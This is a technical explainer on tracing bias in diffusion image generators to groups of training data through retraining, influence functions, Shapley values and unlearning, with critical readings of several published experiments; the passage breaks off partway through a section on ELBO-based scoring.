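# Tracing bias and unwanted behaviour in image generators to their training data

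## How image generators learn from data, and what an audit asks

A text-to-image generator is a machine learning model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers train it on a large collection of captioned images, often scraped from the internet. Its output reflects which subjects and styles are common in that collection, and who tends to appear in which role. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training images, or groups of images, contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers developed many of these methods for models that classify images or text, where they help to explain errors and find mislabelled examples. Auditors can also use them on image generators. If a generator depicts nearly all doctors as men, or sometimes produces unsafe pictures, an auditor can try to trace the behaviour to part of the training data and then test whether changing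 that part changes the pictures.

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training procedure on which later image generators build. They take a training image and add a little Gaussian noise to it (a small random number for every pixel value), then a little more, over 1,000 steps, until nothing recognisable remains. There is no need to run the steps one at a time, because the noisy image at any step $t$ has a closed form:

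$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the training image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A neural network, written $\varepsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

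$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Each training step draws an image, a step number and some noise at random, mixes them, and slightly adjusts the parameters to move the prediction closer to the noise. The target is all the noise accumulated up to step $t$, not just the last increment, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Predicting the noise also predicts the clean image, since either can be calculated from the other by rearranging the first formula; *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the derivation.

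Nothing in this loss refers to gender, occupation or safety. Many different images could have produced the same noisy picture, so the network cannot recover the exact noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network minimises squared error by predicting the mean of the noise given the noisy picture. This mean is taken over all the training images that might have produced the picture, each weighted by how probable it is as the source, so adding or removing images shifts it. A perfectly fitted model would reproduce the proportions of its training set. If nine in ten pictures captioned "doctor" showed men, about nine in ten generated doctors would be men. Real models do not fit perfectly and can be more or less skewed than their data.

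Generation runs the process backwards. A random seed fixes a starting image of pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampling program subtracts part of it and usually adds a small amount of fresh noise before the next step. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, describe this as a gradual narrowing of the images that could still result. They stopped the generation of a horse picture at various points, completed it many times from each, and measured how often a classifier recognised a horse in the result. Counting steps down from 1,000, that proportion rose steeply between about step 650 and step 500. Features of a picture tend to settle within a short window like this one, partly by chance, so two seeds with the same prompt can produce a man in one picture and a woman in the other.

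*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. An autoencoder, a network that maps each image to a smaller array of numbers (the latent) and back, first compresses the images. Noising and denoising happen in this smaller space, which takes much less computation. A text encoder turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors $\tau_\theta(y)$, and cross-attention layers let every part of the developing image draw on those vectors. The loss is the same as before, except that the network's prediction is now $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$, where $z_t$ is the noisy latent. Developers can reuse one autoencoder for many models, so removing images from the denoiser's training set does not change the autoencoder.

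The last ingredient is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, delete the condition (here, the caption) from a random fraction of training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

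With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction for prompt $c$. A larger $w$ pushes the image further in the direction that separates pictures with this prompt from pictures in general. This makes individual images better but the set of images less varied. The user chooses $w$ after training, so the mix of people in the output can change without any change to the training data.

### Attribution as a question about absent data

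Showing that some training images caused a behaviour requires a comparison with a model trained on different data. In *TRAK*, an attribution method for large models, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) judge an attribution by whether it predicts what the model would have done after training on a different subset of the data. This is a counterfactual, a statement about a model that may never have been trained. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define the influence of one training example as the difference between a measurement on the model trained on all the data and the same measurement on a model trained without that example. The same definition applies to a group, which is any set of training images that the auditor treats as one unit, such as all images from one contributor, in one style or of one class.

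The direct way to find a group's influence is leave-one-group-out retraining. One trains the model again with the same recipe but without the group, and compares the result with the original. For a measured property $F$ and a group $D_k$ within the training set $D$,

$$\text{influence of group } k = F(\theta_D) - F(\theta_{D \setminus D_k}).$$

Suppose 20 per cent of the doctors a model generates are women, and the figure is 35 per cent after retraining without one stock-photo agency's images. The agency's influence on the share of women is then minus 15 percentage points.

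Other methods try to approximate this quantity because measuring it takes so long. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) needed about 208 hours to carry out the comparison for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. For Stable Diffusion, they further trained copies of the same released model, each on all artistic styles but one, rather than training each reference model from scratch. This is a sensible shortcut, but it covers only the data used in the further training, not the original training set.

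Chance increases the number of training runs needed to measure the effect of removing data. Training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. Comparing one model trained with the data to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing distributions of models, over many runs with and without the data. In a small regression example of theirs, the data point whose removal most changed the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the distribution as a whole. Removing the latter mainly made the outcome less certain. In an audit, the equivalent would be a group whose removal leaves the average share of women unchanged but makes that share vary more from one training run to the next. In *LoRIF* (2026), a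 paper on attribution for language models, measuring 50 single removals over 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs, on a small model and only 1,024 passages of text. Chance also affects estimates that need less computation. In experiments in *f-INE* (2025), common attribution methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

### Bias appears only over many pictures

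An image generator's bias towards showing doctors as men exists only in the proportion of men over many pictures, so no single picture of a male doctor is biased. This makes bias a different target for attribution from most of those that researchers have studied.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) distinguish local from global properties in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*. A local property describes one generated image, such as how likely that image is under the model. A global property describes the model's output as a whole, and can be any function that takes a model and returns a single number. Examples include the share of "doctor" images that show women, the average quality of the images, and the demographic diversity of the people in them. Lin and colleagues found that existing attribution methods for diffusion models explained local properties.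 More recent work has mostly refined the attribution of local properties. The methods that *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) surveys trace single concepts within a generated image, or single regions of it, to training data.

Some unwanted behaviour calls for a local answer. If a generator reproduces a photographer's picture almost exactly, the complaint is about that output, and it is useful to know which training image it came from. An unsafe picture can raise the same kind of question. But an auditor may also want to know how often a model produces unsafe pictures in response to harmless prompts, and that rate is a global property, like the share of women.

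Averaging the attribution scores of a thousand generated doctors can fail to show which training images affect the share of women among them. A local score usually measures how much a group of training images raises the likelihood of one generated image, and likelihoods can rise without any change in proportions. Suppose the model learned what wards and white coats look like from a group of hospital photographs. Without them, every picture of a doctor would become less likely, whether it showed a man or a woman. The group would get a high score on every image, but removing it might not change the share of women at all. Another group might have a small effect on each image, slightly positive for men and slightly negative for women, and shift the share a good deal. Lin and colleagues tried averaging local scores over generated images and concluded that this was not enough to determine who contributed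 to a global property.

### Why groups, and why their effects do not add up

Auditors work with groups of images partly because a developer can drop a data source, renegotiate with a contributor or filter out a category, but would rarely decide anything about one image among millions. The more basic reason is that images can be redundant. If a training set holds two near-identical pictures, removing either one changes almost nothing because the other remains, but removing both can change the model noticeably. The influence of the pair can therefore be much larger than the sum of the two pictures' separate influences.

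Influence functions are gradient-based estimates of how a model would change if one training example had slightly less weight. The effect of a group is normally estimated by adding up the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the accuracy of these sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, holding between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the data. Most groups were deliberately made of similar examples to make the sums more likely to fail. The researchers then retrained the model without each group and compared the actual effect with the sum. The sums put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far off on the size of the effects, mostly underestimating them.

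The paper's analysis of repeated examples shows where the shortfall comes from. If a group consists of $k$ copies of one example, the effect of removing it is approximately

$$\frac{\text{summed influence}}{1 - k\,h},$$

where $h$ measures how much of the model's information in that direction one copy supplies. When the rest of the dataset contains plenty of similar material, $kh$ is small and the sum is about right. When $kh$ is 0.5 the true effect is twice the sum, and when it is 0.9 the true effect is ten times the sum. The error is greatest when little similar data would remain after the removal. If something like this holds for image generators, it is bad news for bias audits in particular, since a small set of pictures that supplies nearly all of a model's women surgeons is just such a case.

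It is less clear whether it does hold. Koh and colleagues studied simple models and left neural networks as an open question. They also constructed artificial cases in which the estimated and actual effects had opposite signs. Murata and colleagues also expect sums to fail for diffusion models, because groups interact through features they share in the network. The good ranking in the 2019 experiments is therefore encouraging for some real datasets, but it is not a guarantee.

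### Scoring an attribution method against retraining

Since the approximations can go wrong, researchers need a way to grade them. Looking at the top-ranked training images and checking whether they resemble the output is tempting, but Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity does not fully capture influence. They introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a more objective test. For groups it works as follows. Draw a number of random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the groups, for instance half of them each time. Train a model on each subset and measure the property $F$. For each subset, also add up the attribution scores $\tau_k$ of the groups in it, which gives the method's prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between measurements and predictions:

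$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{F(\theta_{S_j})\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{k \in S_j} \tau_k\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one, and a negative score means it tended to get the order backwards. Many papers give the score as a percentage. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable score, and the same models can be reused to grade any number of methods.

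The score has three limits for an audit. It measures whether predictions are in the right order but ignores their sizes, so a method with the weakness that Koh and colleagues found could score very well and still badly underestimate how much the share of women would change. It also adds up individual scores by construction. Finally, it uses random subsets, whereas an auditor usually wants to remove one coherent group.

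Top-1 agreement, a simpler measure, is the percentage of generated images for which the method and leave-one-group-out retraining give the highest influence to the same group. With ten groups, guessing would score about 10 per cent. Murata and colleagues favour measures like this because a correlation over the full ranking gives the unimportant groups at the bottom as much weight as the main contributors at the top. In their comparison on artistic styles, one method had a slightly better full-ranking correlation than another (0.147 against 0.117) but found the top style for only 4.7 per cent of images, against 33.8 per cent for the other. For a global property, each model has only one ranking of groups, so its top-1 agreement is either 0 or 100 per cent.

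Some researchers use other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes benchmarks in which the right answer is known in advance. For example, someone fine-tunes an image generator on particular pictures, and the attribution method has to rank those pictures first. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) argues that the only reliable test is to delete the images that a method identifies, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether it can still produce the picture in question.

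### The steps of an audit

An audit for bias has five steps: measuring the behaviour, choosing the groups, estimating each group's influence, changing the data, and measuring again.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) defines bias, for a given prompt and guidance scale, as the share of a demographic group among the generated images minus a target share. The target might be an equal split or the share in the training data. If 70 per cent of the doctors are men in both the generated and the training images, the model is biased relative to an equal split but not relative to the training data. The auditor also has to fix the prompts and the guidance scale, and generate enough pictures. If 30 of 100 generated doctors are women, sampling error alone leaves the true share uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way; with 1,000 pictures, the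 uncertainty falls to about 3 points. At that scale, a classifier normally does the counting. *Debias Anything* (2026), which proposes a method for steering such proportions, notes that the measured gaps are only as reliable as the classifiers, which have biases of their own and may impose fixed categories, such as two genders and four races.

The choice of groups limits what the audit can find. If the skew comes from a captioning habit common to every source, splitting the data by source will show many small influences and no main cause. Murata and colleagues assign each training image to exactly one group and leave overlapping groups to future work, although a picture of a male surgeon from a stock-photo agency belongs to several. A group's size is an unreliable guide to its influence. Koh and colleagues examined two language datasets and found that groups with more examples had more influence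 in one, but that size and influence were unrelated in the other, where each group was the work of a single crowdworker.

For the third step, full retraining is the most trustworthy option when there are few groups and the model is small. Otherwise the auditor has to approximate. Some methods train many models that take less compute on subsets of the groups, then compute Shapley values, which average a group's effect over all the orders in which the groups could be added to the training set. Others use unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it behaves as if a group had never been in its training data. Still others use gradient-based estimates such as influence functions. Nearly all these methods require access to the training data and the model's parameters, and outsiders often have neither.

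Changing the data can mean removing a group of images, giving it less weight or adding new images. The estimates mostly concern removal, and it is risky to use them to predict the effect of adding images. Koh and colleagues point out that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one. A developer who relies on such an estimate when adding pictures of women doctors may see less improvement than predicted.

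The final measurement repeats the first on a model trained with the changed data, using the same prompts, settings and classifier. Lin and colleagues do this by removing the contributors that a method ranks highest, retraining, and recording the relative change in the property. Measuring image quality and other attributes at the same time is also useful, because a group that lowers the share of women may also supply most of the model's training pictures of hospitals. If the share of women does not change, and repeated training runs rule out chance, the group was not the cause, even if the method gave it a high score.

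## Retraining on subsets to explain demographic diversity

Leave-one-group-out retraining removes only one group at a time. If two stock-photo agencies supply similar pictures of male doctors, an auditor might wrongly clear both, because one agency's pictures remain when the other's are removed. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what each group adds to many different subsets of the data. They applied the method to a generator trained on celebrity portraits to find which people in the training set made the generated faces more diverse. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how groups of training data influence the global properties of a diffusion model before.

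### Dividing the effect among overlapping groups

Suppose a generator's training pictures of doctors come from three groups, A, B and C, and an auditor has trained a separate model on every combination of them. The property measured is the percentage of each model's "doctor" images that show men. The numbers are invented, and the value of 50% for a model with no training data is a convention, since such a model produces only noise.

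| Training data | None | A | B | C | A+B | A+C | B+C | A+B+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 50 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 85 |

Without A, the share of men falls from 85 to 70 per cent, so A's leave-one-out influence is 15 percentage points. B's is also 15. Without C, the share rises to 90 per cent, so C's influence is −5. These influences add up to 25 points, but the full training set raises the share by 35 points, from 50 to 85 per cent. The totals differ mainly because A and B are partly redundant. A adds 30 points to a model with no other data but only 10 to a model that already has B. Leave-one-out doesn't measure the larger effect because it removes A only from a training set that includes B.

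The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, takes both situations into account. Imagine adding the groups one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. A group's Shapley value is the average change in the property when that group joins, over all possible orders. For $n$ groups, the value of group $k$ is

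$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus D_k} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[F(\theta_{S\cup D_k}) - F(\theta_S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every subset of the other groups, including the empty one. The factor in front of the brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ come before group $k$.

Three groups can be added in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 30 points each time. It comes second in two others, adding 10 points after B and 20 after C. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 15 each time. Its average contribution is 20 points, as is B's. C adds nothing when it comes first, lowers the share by 10 points when it comes second and lowers it by 5 when it comes last, so its average is −5. The three averages must add up to 35 points because every order starts at 50 and ends at 85.

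This last condition is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that is efficient and meets three other conditions: groups with identical effects get equal values, a group that never changes anything gets zero, and when two properties are added together, each group's value for the sum is the sum of its separate values. These guarantees matter most when money is at stake, and much of the paper concerns fair credit for the people who supply data.

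An auditor needs to read the Shapley values more carefully, because they do not predict the effect of removing a group. A's Shapley value is 20, but removing A lowers the share of men by 15 points, which is its leave-one-out influence. Removing A and B together lowers the share by 35 points, whereas their Shapley values add up to 40 and their leave-one-out influences to 30. The Shapley values also depend on the figure for the untrained model. If the auditor had entered 0 instead of 50, each group's value would have risen by about 17 points. The order of the groups would have stayed the same, but C would have appeared to push the generator towards men, with a value of about +12.

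### Estimating the values from a sample

The number of subsets doubles with every added group. Three groups have eight, but 50 people have about a thousand trillion, so nobody can train a model on each. Lin and colleagues instead train on a random sample of $M$ subsets and fit a weighted least-squares regression. The regression treats the property as a baseline plus a fixed amount $\beta_k$ for every group present, and finds the amounts that fit best:

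$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(F(\theta_\emptyset) + \sum_{k\in S_j}\beta_k - F(\theta_{S_j})\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta_k = F(\theta_D)-F(\theta_\emptyset)$$

Here $\theta_\emptyset$ is the untrained model. The weighting comes from the sampling: the probability of drawing a subset $S$ is proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With these weights, a fit to all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values. For the three groups above, the best fit is 20, 20 and −5. It correctly predicts 90 per cent men for A and B together, but it predicts 70 per cent for A alone, where the true figure is 80. The error arises because the fit adds a fixed amount for each group, while A matters more when B is absent.

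The sampling rule favours very small and very large subsets. With 50 people, nearly a quarter of the sampled subsets contain either one person or all but one. The estimate therefore relies heavily on models trained on very little data, and these models may not resemble any that a developer would release.

### Pruning the model and fine-tuning it on each subset

Training a new model for each subset takes a long time, even with only a few hundred subsets. Lin and colleagues shorten the work by starting from the finished model. They delete the weights closest to zero, which cuts the face generator from 274 million parameters to 70.9 million, and train the smaller model on all the data until it works well again. For each sampled subset, they train a copy of this smaller model for 500 more steps on that subset alone, compared with 20,000 steps for the original model. This extra training is meant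 to remove the influence of people outside the subset, which makes it a simple form of unlearning.

Each subset takes 22.9 minutes on average, about half for training and half for generating the test images. Retraining from scratch takes about four hours, or 10.4 times as long. Part of the saving comes from generation, because the pruned model produces the images in less than half the time. Eight graphics processors could process 500 subsets in under a day, compared with 10.4 days for full retraining.

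Pruning also seems to improve the estimates, at least for faces. After the same number of fine-tuning steps, the estimates had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 26.3 per cent with the pruned model and 13.8 per cent with the unpruned one. This may be because a smaller model forgets more quickly, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

### The experiment on celebrity faces

The training set consisted of 895 portraits of 50 people, drawn at random from the better-represented celebrities in a collection called CelebA-HQ. Each person was one group. To measure diversity, the researchers generated 1,024 faces with the full model and passed them through the image encoder of BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The encoder turns each face into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted similar lists into 20 clusters. For every other model, the researchers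 generated another 1,024 faces and assigned them to the same clusters. The property was the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$. Entropy is 0 if all the faces fall into one cluster and reaches its maximum, about 3.0, if they are spread evenly over all 20.

Lin and colleagues then tested the Shapley estimates against models retrained from scratch on random subsets that held a quarter, a half or three quarters of the people, with 100 subsets of each size. The table gives the LDS for each size, in per cent.

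| Method | A quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from pruned, fine-tuned models | 10.1 | 26.3 | 24.1 |
| Shapley values from fully retrained models | 31.5 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Pixel similarity (maximum) | 9.5 | 21.7 | 24.8 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 11.9 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| D-TRAK | −30.8 | −27.2 | −23.7 |

In the paper's main comparison, which uses subsets of half the people, the shortcut scores highest, at 26.3 per cent. Pixel similarity, a crude alternative, compares training photographs with generated faces pixel by pixel and scores each person by their best-matching photograph. It reaches 21.7 per cent without any retraining, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. The shortcut is ahead of pixel similarity by about half a point on subsets of a quarter of the people, well within the margins of error, and slightly behind on subsets of three quarters.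 The paper's claim that the shortcut consistently outperforms the alternatives therefore does not hold for faces. D-TRAK, a gradient-based method, tended to rank the models in reverse order at all three subset sizes, possibly because the people who raise the likelihood of typical faces also make the output less varied.

A rank correlation of 26 per cent is weak. If predictions and measurements are roughly normally distributed, it means the method would correctly pick the more diverse of two retrained models about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for pixel similarity and 50 per cent for random guessing.

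The removal test gave clearer results. Lin and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of people with the highest Shapley values, retrained the model, and found that diversity fell by 7.8 per cent. When they kept only the top 60 per cent, it rose by 20.0 per cent. Both models were trained on 30 people, so the number of people does not explain the difference. When they ranked people by pixel similarity instead, diversity fell by 6.6 per cent in the first test and rose by 8.9 per cent in the second. With a variant of influence functions, it rose by 0.2 and 6.0 per cent, so even a ranking with little predictive power raised diversity when they kept its top 60 per cent. Part of the 20 per cent rise may therefore come from training on fewer people, and removing 20 people at random would show how much.

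These percentages are changes in entropy, so a fall of 7.8 per cent does not mean that 7.8 per cent fewer faces belonged to minorities. Entropy over 20 clusters cannot exceed 3.0, so it can rise by 20 per cent only if it started at 2.5 or lower, and 2.5 is the entropy of about 12 equally common clusters. If it started at 2.5, removing the top contributors reduced the equivalent number of clusters from about 12 to 10, while keeping only the top contributors raised it to about 20.

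### Why faces scored lower than objects and paintings

The same method scored about 61 per cent on two other datasets. The first, CIFAR-20, has 10,000 tiny pictures in 20 classes, with each class as a group. The property there was the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier labels the generated images confidently and the images span many classes. The second has 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists, and the property was the score that a model that rates beauty gave to the best tenth of the generated images. According to the appendix, the figure for paintings came from fine-tuning without pruning, and the pruned version scored 51.6 per cent.

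The number of groups cannot explain the low score for faces, since there were five times as many artists as celebrities. The shortcut explains only part of it. On subsets of half the celebrities, Shapley values from fully retrained models scored only 28.6 per cent, so even perfect unlearning would not have helped much. The shortcut had a larger effect on the smallest subsets, where it lowered the score from 31.5 to 10.1 per cent.

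Sampling more subsets might help, but the evidence is mixed. With full retraining, the score for half the people was 35.1 per cent after 300 subsets and 28.6 per cent after 500. With the shortcut, it went from 26.8 per cent after 200 subsets to 12.7 per cent after 300 and back to 27.2 per cent after 400. These swings are much larger than the published margin of about 3 points, which reflects variation between test sets and not the choice of subsets used to estimate the values. A 5-point lead over pixel similarity is therefore not very secure.

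Entropy itself is probably part of the difficulty. A woman's portraits make the output more varied if most of the other people are men, and less varied if most are women. Her contribution can therefore be positive or negative depending on who else is in the training set, and no single number per person can capture that. The Shapley value averages her contribution over different subsets, which is reasonable for sharing credit but gives poor predictions for any particular subset.

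A high LDS does not guarantee a large effect either. Removing the top 40 per cent of artists by Shapley value lowered the beauty score by only 1.9 per cent, although the method predicted the order of the retrained models far better than for faces. For CIFAR-20, with a similar LDS, the corresponding fall was 23.2 per cent.

### Entropy and the clusters as measures of fairness

Entropy does not depend on which cluster is which. A generator that shows 80 per cent men and 20 per cent women has the same entropy as one that shows the reverse, so an auditor cannot tell from entropy alone which way the output is skewed.

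Entropy can even rise when a minority disappears. Suppose one of the 20 clusters holds 24 per cent of the faces and each of the others holds 4 per cent. The entropy is then 2.79. If one of the small clusters vanished and the faces spread evenly over the remaining 19, entropy would rise to 2.94. The generator would count as more diverse by this measure, although it no longer showed one group. A fairness audit would need to track the share of each group of concern, or the distance from a stated target.

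It is also unclear whether the clusters correspond to demographic groups. Lin and colleagues took the idea of measuring entropy over clusters from *Stable Bias*, a study by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues of how text-to-image systems represent people. According to *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), *Stable Bias* steered the encoding with a question such as "What word best describes this person's ethnicity?" to focus it on one attribute. Lin and colleagues describe using only the image encoder. Without a question, faces may cluster by hairstyle, pose, lighting or background as easily as by gender or ethnicity. Checking the clusters against labels from human viewers would help, but it would not fully settle the question because, as Luccioni and colleagues point out, common definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of real people, which fit artificial faces poorly.

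The clusters also come from the full model's output. If a retrained model produced a badly distorted face, or a kind of face that the full model never produced, the procedure would still assign it to one of the existing 20 clusters. Since many of the sampled subsets contain only one person, some of the measured diversity could come from poor images.

Lin and colleagues found that the people with the highest values came from a range of backgrounds and tended to belong to the smaller clusters. This is plausible, and roughly what simple counting would predict. If a generator with 274 million parameters mostly reproduces the kinds of people in its 895 training images, adding someone from a rare cluster raises entropy almost by definition. The researchers tested a rough version of this idea by scoring people on how far their photographs were from the average face of each cluster. This method scored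 between 4 and 22 per cent, depending on the variant and the size of the subsets.

A web-scale training set would pose different problems because it can hold billions of images, most people in it appear rarely, and its sources overlap. It could be split into 50 groups, but each would contain a mixture of all kinds of people, and its effect on diversity might be too small to distinguish from chance. The celebrity generator also generates only faces, so the experiment doesn't show how the people in a training set affect the way a model depicts doctors.

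### The assumptions behind the error bound

The paper includes a proof that the shortcut approaches full retraining, under strong assumptions. The proof treats the training loss as convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys to get stuck in, and as changing smoothly. Under these conditions, $k$ steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size $\alpha$ bring the loss to within

$$\frac{\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^{*}\rVert^2}{2k\alpha}$$

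of its minimum, where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point and $\theta^{*}$ the minimum. As the number of steps grows without limit, fine-tuning arrives at the same place as training the pruned model on the subset from scratch. The only error left is the difference between pruned and unpruned models.

The loss of a diffusion model's neural network is not convex, and the face experiment used 500 steps. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from all 50 people, and because the loss has many local minima, the model may settle in one where it still reflects people outside the subset. The argument also wrongly concludes that two models with the same minimal loss must be identical. Even a convex loss can reach its minimum at more than one set of parameters.

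A second result concerns the Shapley values themselves. If the average worst-case difference in the property between pruned and unpruned models, over all possible subsets, is $C$, the estimated values satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{n}\,C.$$

This allows a typical error of $2C$ per person across the $n$ people. The original model's entropy was at most 2.5, so the average value per person could not exceed 0.05. For the bound to keep errors below that average, the entropies of the pruned and unpruned models would have to differ by less than 0.025 on every one of a thousand trillion subsets. The actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound does not guarantee that the ranking of people is right.

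Experiments are more informative. Lin and colleagues compared the shortcut with full retraining on 100 subsets and found that agreement generally improved with more fine-tuning steps, but running time grew in proportion. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, measured the remaining error on CIFAR-20, Post-Impressionist paintings and product photographs from 100 fashion brands. This error was two to three times the difference between two full training runs that differed only in their random seed.

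### A later test, and an audit of ten hospitals

Lu and colleagues also tested the shortcut again with somewhat different models and properties, and it did much worse. On CIFAR-20 its LDS was 40.0 per cent for the Inception Score, below the 48.3 per cent of leave-one-out retraining, and −14.1 per cent for another common measure of image quality. The score for paintings fell to 18.9 per cent. For the visual variety of the fashion photographs, it was 20.3 per cent on subsets of half the brands, 4.3 per cent on a quarter and −2.2 per cent on three quarters. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the set-ups differ, but they suggest that the original 61 per cent depended a good deal on the particular experiment.

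They attribute part of the problem to the regression. In artificial examples with ten groups, weighted least squares recovered the Shapley values almost perfectly when the groups' effects added up. When groups interacted strongly, its error after 512 evaluations was still about eight times that of a method based on decision trees, which can represent interactions. Redundant sources of doctor pictures interact in this way.

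Their own method uses decision trees and doesn't train on subsets. It requires each group to have its own prompts, such as an artist's name. To imitate a model trained on artists A and B, it takes images that the full model generates for the prompts naming A and B, mixes them in the right proportions, and measures the property on the mixture. It then fits the decision trees to predict the property from which groups are present, and calculates the Shapley values exactly from the trees. On the fashion photographs, this method's LDS for variety was between 28 and 32 per cent at all three subset sizes.

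Lu and colleagues used Shapley values to audit a version of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on 9,922 close-up photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals. On the generated images, one classifier's predictions of the patient's sex had a correlation of 0.21 with another classifier's predictions of melanoma, a skin cancer. Ideally the correlation would be close to zero. The Shapley values pointed to one hospital, whose photographs often contained visible hairs. These hairs are more common on male patients and are dark, like the pigment associated with melanoma. When the researchers retrained the model without that hospital's photographs, the correlation fell to 0.0005.

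Removing a different hospital, the one where sex and melanoma correlated most strongly in the training labels, reduced the correlation only to 0.11. An auditor who looked for the cause in the labels would therefore have chosen the wrong hospital, which is a good reason to measure influence instead of inferring it from the composition of the data.

The sex classifier was only moderately accurate, and may itself have relied on hair. The paper reports only one correlation for each retrained model, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another random seed. One of the published figures must be a misprint, because a correlation of 0.0005 would need many millions of images to be as statistically significant as the paper reports. There were only ten hospitals, so ten fine-tuning runs would have directly shown the effect of removing each one.

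Lu and colleagues warn against using contribution scores alone to decide which data to delete. Which groups score lowest depends on the property being measured. A developer who removes the groups that contribute least to image quality may remove unusual images of minorities and make the generator more biased.

Their method is also limited for auditing occupational bias because it assumes that removing one group leaves the images for every other group's prompts nearly unchanged. This is plausible when each prompt names a hospital or an artist, but many sources contribute to what a generator draws for "doctor". Mixing images from the full model cannot show how the images for that one prompt would change if a source were missing. To find out, the auditor needs a model from which the source's influence has been removed by retraining or unlearning.

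## Removing a group by unlearning

An auditor can train the finished model a little further so that it behaves as if a group of images had never been in its training data, instead of retraining it without them. Murata and colleagues' method, GUDA, does this once for each group, then measures how much less likely a generated image is under each unlearned model than under the original. It counts the group whose removal lowers the likelihood the most as the main contributor. The auditor can reuse the unlearned models to score any number of images.

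Lin and colleagues also used a simple form of unlearning, but they needed hundreds of subsets to estimate Shapley values. GUDA needs only one extra model per group because it estimates leave-one-group-out influence.

### Scoring an image with the ELBO

A model's log-likelihood for an image is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to it. Calculating it for a diffusion model means solving a differential equation for every image and every model, which takes too long for routine use. GUDA uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which takes less computation and can never exceed the log-likelihood:

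$$\text{ELBO}(x_0;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}) - \log q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big] \le \log p_\theta(x_0)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are increasingly noisy versions of the image $x_0$, $q$ is the fixed process that adds the noise, and $p_\theta$ is the generation process the model has learned. To estimate the ELBO, one adds noise to the generated image and compares the model's next denoising step with the ideal step, which can be computed because the clean image is known. The larger the differences over all the steps, the lower the ELBO. A model that has learned a lot about horses makes small errors when denoising a picture of a horse, so such pictures get a high ELBO.

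The score of group $k$ for an image is the drop in its ELBO when the model unlearns the group:

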